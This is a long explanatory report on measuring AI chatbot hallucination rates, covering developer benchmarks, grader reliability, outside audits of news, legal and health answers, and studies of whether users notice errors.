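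The questions came from FActScore and LongFact. LongFact's questions cover either broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, using figures from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. "GPT-5 thinking" is the version that reasons before it answers.

| Questions | GPT-5 thinking, search on | GPT-5 thinking, search off | o3, search on | o3, search off |
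|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Turning search off roughly quadrupled the error rate for biographies but raised it much less for concepts. This fits the idea that models recall arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth, less reliably than knowledge that many texts repeat.

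GPT-5's 3.7 percent compares with 41.7 percent of claims that failed the check when ChatGPT wrote biographies in 2023. Part of the drop comes from the change of reference, because a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia no longer has to count against the model. Error rates also did not fall with every new model. Human Progress, quoting *Nature*, reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not reason before answering, got 1.1 percent of its claims about objects wrong with search off. That is slightly better than GPT-5 and far better than o3, which was released between the two.

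In the same article, AI researcher Akari Asai said that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39 percent of its citations wrong.

### Errors in real use

People don't usually ask ChatGPT for biographies, so OpenAI also tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often users encounter false statements. A grading model with web access checked the replies for major and minor factual errors. The results with search on come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

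| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main (the faster version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply roughly one wrong claim per response from GPT-4o and about one in every three responses from GPT-5 thinking. GPT-5 thinking made fewer wrong claims than o3 and nearly as many correct ones. The improvement in the faster version of GPT-5 is a little less impressive because it also made fewer correct claims than GPT-4o.

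GPT-5 thinking's two error rates are similar, but one is the share of claims that are wrong and the other is the share of responses with a major error. If its errors had been spread evenly over claims, about 29 percent of its responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8 percent contained a major error, so either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses.

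OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With search on, its hallucination rate was below 1 percent in each of five fields, including law, finance and news. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave responses with errors 30 percent less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but acknowledged that the models grading the responses could make errors. These are the company's own measurements, and outside audits of chatbots use other questions and standards.

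These results are safer to compare within one system card than across several, so they shouldn't be read as one long decline. AIgazine, a news site, gives the December figures for GPT-5 thinking as 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of responses, compared with 4.5 and 4.8 percent in August. If these figures are right, the rate per claim fell while the rate per response rose for what was nominally the same model, so OpenAI must have changed the conversations, the grader or the version of the model it tested.

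OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests on harder material, conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, which offset most of the improvement.

Suppose one model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 5 percent of them wrong, while another makes 13 and gets 3.9 percent wrong. If the errors are independent, about 40 percent of each model's answers will contain at least one error. The second model is better for a reader who wants one fact, but no better for a reader who needs a whole answer free of errors.

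OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counts only responses. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a larger improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially when the model had little time to reason. OpenAI warned that it expected error rates to be much higher in these conversations than in ordinary use.

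The repeated-error measure somewhat overstates the improvement in new models. OpenAI chose the conversations because an earlier model had made errors in them, so a new model that was no more accurate overall, but made different errors, would still repeat few of the reported ones. The count of all errors is better evidence, and it has also fallen.

### Summaries of a given document

A grader can check a summary against the source document alone. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a public leaderboard that does this since 2023. It asks each model to summarize a set of articles without making inferences or using outside knowledge. A separate program, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

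Vectara's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's summaries that contain claims the source article doesn't support, even if those claims are true. The rate excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the top 25 models included only those that summarized at least 95 percent.

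By 2025 the leading models' hallucination rates were too close for a useful ranking. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives rates of 1.4 percent for GPT-5, 1.49 percent for GPT-4o and 1.8 percent for GPT-4. Late that year, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words). About half of the new articles were difficult, including a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

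GPT-5's rate rose from 1.4 percent to more than 10 percent on the new articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, reached 13.6 percent. The lowest rate, 3.3 percent, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper Google model. CodingFleet lists rates from May 2026 that are not much better: 9.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

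The models had not become worse. The low rates from the old test were for summaries of short, simple articles, and companies that had quoted them as general error rates were overstating their models' accuracy. It is less clear why some of the most capable models do worse than cheap ones. They may draw more inferences, which Vectara's instructions forbid even when the inference is correct. Length also complicates the comparison, because Vectara allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as its article. Summaries of longer articles can therefore contain more claims, and one bad claim may be enough to fail a summary.

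Google DeepMind (2024) created a broader test called FACTS Grounding. Its documents are also up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as medicine, law and finance. The tasks include answering questions and rephrasing as well as summarizing. The Decoder reports that people wrote and checked them, and avoided any that needed expert knowledge or mathematics. Graders disqualify a response that doesn't properly address the request, so a model can't score well just by saying little. Several different models grade each response, and their scores are averaged to limit the effect of any one model's bias.

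Google DeepMind later made this one of four tests in its FACTS suite, alongside tests of recall, web search and answering questions about images. When it launched the suite in December 2025, every model tested scored below 70 percent overall.

### How reliable are the graders?

Nearly all these numbers depend on one language model judging another. This works very well for short answers such as those in SimpleQA, but claims in long answers are harder to judge, even for people. When two of the annotators hired by Min and colleagues labeled the same biographies, they agreed on 96 percent of InstructGPT's claims, 90 percent of ChatGPT's and 88 percent of Perplexity's.

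Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also tried automatic graders. A grader that judged claims from memory was very inaccurate. ChatGPT, grading its own biographies this way, gave them a score of 90.1 percent, while the human score was 58.3 percent. Giving the grader relevant Wikipedia passages made it much more accurate. For each of the three systems, the best automatic grader came within 2 percentage points of the human score.

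That accuracy applies to the average, not to each claim. If 60 of 100 claims are true, and a grader rejects 8 of the true ones and accepts 8 of the false ones, it will report the correct score of 60 percent despite misjudging 16 claims. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages judged single claims better than a smaller model combined with a second check, but its overall scores for two of the three systems were further off because it leaned toward accepting false claims. Both graders ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores for 13 sets of biographies had a correlation of 0.99. Automatic graders are therefore more trustworthy for comparing models than for identifying false sentences.

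OpenAI had people check the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with it on 75 percent of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. In an ordinary sample, errors that people missed could explain only part of the 25 percent disagreement, because the grader found errors in at most 13 percent of any model's claims. Either OpenAI checked a sample with unusually many suspected errors, or people also rejected many claims that the grader had accepted.

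Later system cards contain similar cautions. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 in ordinary conversations, but suspected that removing personal details from the text had caused false alarms. OpenAI later acknowledged that its grader for fabricated facts was less precise than its other graders.

Automatic graders of summaries have also needed improvement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Vectara, 2025) introduces a grader called FaithJudge. It uses as examples the hallucinations that people have labeled in other models' summaries of the same article, and it agrees with human judges notably more often than earlier automatic methods. However, people must first label summaries of every article.

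### Comparing repeated answers

A user who asks an obscure question often has no reference to check the answer against. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues described a method that doesn't need one. They ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies, a quantity called semantic entropy.

Counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A language model therefore groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is:

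H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. A high value is a warning that the model is guessing. For a biography, the researchers break the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the model repeatedly.

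The method works well for errors like the three different titles a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation. But it can raise false alarms, since a model asked to name a river in France can give ten different correct answers.

Entropy does not detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned that cracking the knuckles causes arthritis may repeat this false claim ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0, the same as if it had correctly named the capital of France each time. Retrieval can have the same effect. If a chatbot finds the fake papers on bixonimania every time someone asks about the disease, its answers will agree because they all rely on those papers.

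## How often are chatbots wrong about news, law and health?

Developers ran many of the tests described so far, often on a model without web search. Outside auditors have also tested finished products by asking them about news, elections, law and health and having people who know the subject check the answers. The error rates they found range from 9 to 94 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the auditors chose their questions and what they counted as an error.

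### Elections in 2023

Before the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse, the European nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Microsoft's Bing chat with questions about the elections. In *Generative AI and elections* (2023), they reported factual errors in about a third of its answers, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals. It gave evasive answers about 40 percent of the time. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024) quotes the two groups' conclusion that the errors were a "systemic problem". Bing chat searched the web before answering, and election dates are easy to find, so the wrong dates were probably not due to a lack of information.

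Error rates don't measure what people end up believing. The UK's AI Security Institute had people research political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. One false detail in a mostly correct answer about a political issue may do little harm, but a wrong election date can make someone miss the vote.

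### News

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized one of the largest audits of chatbots' news answers, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two news organizations in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot (the new name for Bing chat), Gemini (the successor to Bard) and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The organizers took the questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", from audience searches. The broadcasters asked them in 14 languages between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and in each prompt told the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

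A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which product each came from. They looked for inaccuracy, claims the cited source did not support, opinion presented as fact, opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context. A problem was "significant" if it made a material difference, for example by misleading the reader about the facts.

By this standard, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. This figure includes problems other than false statements. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers, and Gemini accounted for more than half of those. The last column below comes from the counts in the EBU's appendix and leaves out misquotations.

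| Product | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most problems overall but the fewest significant factual errors. With misquotations included, all four products fell between 18 and 22 percent on accuracy.

Many of the factual errors were out-of-date information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Chatbots also misquoted people. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors were on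 strike, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently made up two more.

The journalists may have marked somewhat strictly, because they worked for organizations whose reporting the chatbots use and the EBU wants regulators to act. However, each broadcaster's project team checked that the evidence supported every significant problem its journalists recorded.

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four products in December 2024. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 journalists reviewed the answers to 100 questions and found significant problems in 51 percent of them. In the BBC's part of the 2025 audit, the share was 37 percent. The Decoder's article suggests that future rounds also measure how often human writers make similar mistakes, for comparison.

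That looks like a real improvement, though the two rounds differed in ways that could have biased the comparison in opposite directions. The BBC mostly used paid versions in the first round and used free ones in the second. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, because the broadcasters had to agree on them further in advance. The share of BBC answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be due to chance, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results the following summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

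#### Finding the source of a passage

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested only attribution. Researchers at the center, part of Columbia University's journalism school, took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an excerpt from each to eight chatbots with web search and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They marked the answers to all 1,600 queries by hand.

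The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 percent. A test version of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest, at 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. Grok 3 gave 154 web addresses that led to error pages.

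The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions.

These are poor results for a task that a search engine handles easily. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source among its first three results. But the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong about news, because few people ask a chatbot for the web address of a passage they already have. The researchers also asked about each excerpt only once per chatbot. Some publishers had barred the chatbots from reading their sites, so in those cases the best answer was often "I couldn't find it". The test therefore measured how readily chatbots declined to answer as well as how well they searched.

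#### Questions built on false claims

Some auditors test whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase to developers making the chatbots less likely to decline to answer and giving them access to the web, where they could find the false claims.

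The first reason explains a good deal. The EBU notes that in the same year, chatbots went from declining 31 percent of NewsGuard's questions to declining none. The share of false answers almost doubled, but if every answer that was neither false nor a refusal corrected the false claim, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 percent.

A year later, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots and four search engines on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots corrected most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. One of the 30 questions was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the false claim, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting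 foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Chatbots had more trouble with pictures and breaking news. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking models about claims its reporters were about to debunk. The reporters put each question, neutrally phrased, to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, then marked the answers themselves. They asked again after publishing their article. In five months, they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Grok and ChatGPT both said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv.

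Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. Some entries on the list cover mistakes by as many as four models, so 39 isn't the number of wrong answers either. Thirty-three of the errors came before the fact checks appeared and six came after.

Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a channel for software developers. Google said that when it entered the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact had not tested the usual ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. These are fair reasons not to treat the errors as typical of the consumer products. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time the models could find the published fact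 checks.

### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from web pages and Google displays above the ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd ones. One suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, advice that came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

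Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) that the summaries generally do not hallucinate in the way other language model products do, because they draw on top search results. She said errors usually come from a misread query, a missed nuance or a shortage of good pages on the subject. This reasonably explains the glue advice, which the model copied rather than invented. But the user still gets a false answer, and the summary left out the context of the original Reddit thread, where readers could probably have seen that the advice was a joke.

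Reid also noted that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary searches produced a false summary. But they show that a model connected to a search engine can still give false answers, because it may misidentify the kind of page it has found.

Google restricted the use of satire and ordinary users' posts in its AI summaries, but the summaries continued to make mistakes. Full Fact's *Fact check* reports that in 2025 the organisation used Google Lens, an image search tool, to look up stills from misleading videos it had already debunked. Some of the AI summaries gave false information about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and that June's Air India crash. In NPR's 2026 test, Huo found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

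### Law

The best-known test of general language models on law is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about randomly chosen US federal court cases. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote an opinion, while others asked whether one case agreed with another. The researchers could check most answers automatically against legal records.

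GPT-4 hallucinated on 58 percent of the legal questions and Llama 2 on 88 percent. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on those from the lowest federal courts. The theory of arbitrary facts would predict this, since far fewer people write about an ordinary district court ruling. Most did no better than chance at judging whether two cases agreed. None of the models could look anything up. Lawyers who relied on such systems have cited invented cases in court filings.

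Legal publishers offered retrieval as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI and two products from a competitor, Thomson Reuters, in 2024, with GPT-4 for comparison. They wrote just over 200 questions and marked the answers themselves. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it.

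Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17 percent. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on about 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent.

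Retrieval helped, but it left errors that are hard to spot. In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision that the court had overturned in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. Choosing the right authority is harder than finding a matching passage, because a search can return a ruling that is no longer good law or that applies in another jurisdiction.

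The researchers included questions with false premises and questions about recent changes in the law, so their rates are probably higher than a lawyer would see in routine work. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the product, showed about 90 percent accuracy. Outsiders could not check that figure. The two results may differ as much because of the questions as because of how the answers were marked.

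The British consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools, on subjects that included law and health. Results ranged from 72 percent for Perplexity to 54 percent for Meta AI. The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026) describes these figures as shares of correct answers, while Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* calls them scores. Which? concluded that the tools were very useful for basic research but made too many errors for comfort. In examples from a Which? press release, Copilot answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when an airline cancels or delays a flight, and ChatGPT answered that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries. Neither claim is true for ordinary British travelers.

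Chatbots seem to make recurring errors about rules that differ by place or have recently changed. Czech law does not regulate surrogacy, but Perplexity's answer in the EBU audit was that the law prohibits it. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but several models presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout, and some gave outdated policies or figures as current.

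### Health

Most medical tests of language models give the model a complete written case, which a worried person at home can't supply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference this makes. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK what condition the person in the scenario might have and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

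| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. The conversations show that participants contributed to the failure by leaving out symptoms, and that the models contributed by often suggesting several conditions, only some of them relevant, from which participants had to choose. Small changes in wording could also change the models' advice. When two people described much the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

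A test of the model's medical knowledge would reveal few of these failures. The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have tried less hard than real patients, but the control group was acting too. The trial used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would probably help more than knowing more medicine.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product that OpenAI had built for health questions. They wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances to get 960 answers, and compared these with doctors' judgments of how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health recognized typical emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of all emergency cases. It was also more likely to change its advice if the description mentioned a friend or relative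 playing down the symptoms.

The 52 percent is a share of emergencies only, which are a small part of what people ask about. Errors in emergencies can be fatal, so an average over all health questions would hide the most important result.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Error rates depend heavily on how answers are marked. Of the 2,709 answers in the EBU's study, 17 percent had a significant factual error, 45 percent had a significant problem of any kind, and 81 percent had at least a minor problem. These studies therefore don't show that chatbots are worse at law than at news.

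The choice of questions matters just as much. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. An auditor could get either figure with the same chatbot and the same marking by choosing different questions.

Even the ranking of chatbots differs between tests. ChatGPT had the highest rate of significant factual errors in the EBU audit. But *Introducing NewsBench*, which presents Forum AI's own test of news answers ahead of the US midterm elections, ranks it as the most accurate of four chatbots. About 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error, compared with 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. Good sources did not ensure accurate answers, since Claude had the best score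 for source quality.

Benchmark scores also differ, because some count single claims instead of whole answers and others leave out web search. The products also change faster than auditors can publish. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the EBU's members questioned it, but had moved to GPT-5 when the report came out four months later.

### Are the products improving?

Repeated audits are the best evidence of a trend, but few exist. The BBC's two audits suggest that news answers improved in the first half of 2025, mainly in sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. NewsGuard's audits suggest that chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones because they had stopped declining to answer. Whether that is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

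The 2026 audits suggest that some older failures have become less common. In 2023, Bing chat got election dates wrong and invented scandals. In 2026, chatbots corrected most of the foreign propaganda in NPR's test, and no model in Full Fact's benchmark repeated the main false claims behind its more sensitive civic questions. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgment, in ways that can support conspiracy theories.

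Chatbots probably make fewer plain factual errors on well-covered subjects now than they did in 2023, as the developers' own tests also indicate. The size of the improvement is unknown, because nobody put the 2023 questions to the 2026 products under the same rules. The evidence is weakest for law and for medical conversations, where the main studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

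## Do users notice the errors?

The harm a chatbot's false answers do depends on how readers respond to them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three responses: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it against another source, and relying on it. People can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at suspicion. Researchers therefore know more about how often people accept false answers than about why.

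### Judging an answer by how it reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can spot a wrong answer from its wording. They had three language models answer exam or trivia questions and explain their answers, then showed the explanations to 301 American adults. Each person read 40 explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

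To score the estimates, the researchers compared every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate / all pairs

A reader who guesses scores about 0.5, and one who always rates right answers above wrong ones scores 1. The researchers also scored each model's internal probabilities, which the readers never saw. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style.

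| Questions and model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Short answer, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

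People who saw the multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so these results are weak evidence of how well a lawyer would notice errors about law.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. ChatGPT's trainers had also preferred longer answers, so post-training may have taught the model a style that makes its errors more convincing.

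### Conversational and friendly chatbots

A conversational style can also make people more willing to believe a chatbot. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who used a highly conversational version found the false information more credible than those who used a less conversational one.

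Liao and Sundar think conversation suppresses the common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments. In an earlier conference abstract about the experiment, they instead emphasized the feeling of dealing with a social being. The effect is better supported than the explanation. Because the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting in general.

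In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, and the right one was a tigress from Champawat, in India. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that began "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

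Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to nearly a fourfold one. Warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

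A chatbot's politeness may even help users. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot to help with it, and found that they were less susceptible to false answers when the chatbot was polite. Politeness differs from warmth, and the tasks differed too, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one on warmth. But the two together are evidence against any simple rule that pleasant chatbots are misleading.

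### How often people check

Surveys are a poor way to find out how many errors people miss, because someone who believes a false answer doesn't know to report it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82 percent of participants were familiar with hallucinations. Sixty-eight percent said they had experienced one, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", a caution that applies to everyone in the survey. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognized them by poor content quality. That would not have helped with Kubacka's electromagnon, which was described with enough polish to make her wonder whether it was real.

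Self-reports of checking are also weak evidence, because people may forget what they did or want to seem careful. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants install a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited. Each question page had a button that opened a Google search for the question.

Most participants either always checked or never did. For every question, 82 of the 199 (41 percent) visited at least one outside website that was not an AI tool, while 63 (32 percent) did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to how often people checked it. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but their sense of difficulty was an unreliable guide, since it also led them to reject right answers.

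The 41 percent is probably higher than in everyday use, because the participants knew that the extension was recording them and had a search button in front of them. Checking everything is unrealistic. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88 percent of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

Checking didn't help much, either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were slightly more accurate. The choice of questions may explain much of this. The researchers wrote five of the six questions, looking for subjects on which sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. Someone checking a simple fact, such as the date of an election, should do better. Still, Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching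 online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

Participants who said they knew more about a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, while those who knew more about chatbots did better.

### General warnings

The early chatbots came with general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which their developers cited when defending the chatbots' release. Blanchard and colleagues found that the evidence for warnings of this kind was the weakest and most mixed of any they reviewed. In one trial they describe, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard warning made no detectable difference to how far the students followed its advice.

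Even a warning that people take seriously may not help them find errors. If it makes a reader ten percentage points less confident in every answer, the answers keep the same ranking by confidence, so the reader's AUC does not change. The reader may be less overconfident on average but still won't know which answer to doubt. Another study in the review similarly found that information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

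A warning beside the answer does not solve this problem if every answer gets the same warning. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not lower their trust.

Warnings seem to work better when they are specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people read short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, they caught more errors and relied on the system more appropriately. Users of a general chatbot could get similar advice, for example that it often confuses the rules of different countries or invents references to obscure papers. This advice would go out of date as the models changed, and readers would have to remember it at the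 right moment.

### Signals about a particular answer

A model can express doubt in the answer itself. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had models include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers, and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

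This is the most encouraging result in the research on wording, but it comes from a simulation. None of the participants used a chatbot whose expressions of doubt were consistently reliable, so nobody could learn to trust them. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also did not improve the participants' own answers, because a reader who learns that option A is doubtful still has to choose among B, C and D. Outside an experiment, doubt is more useful because a reader can look the answer up.

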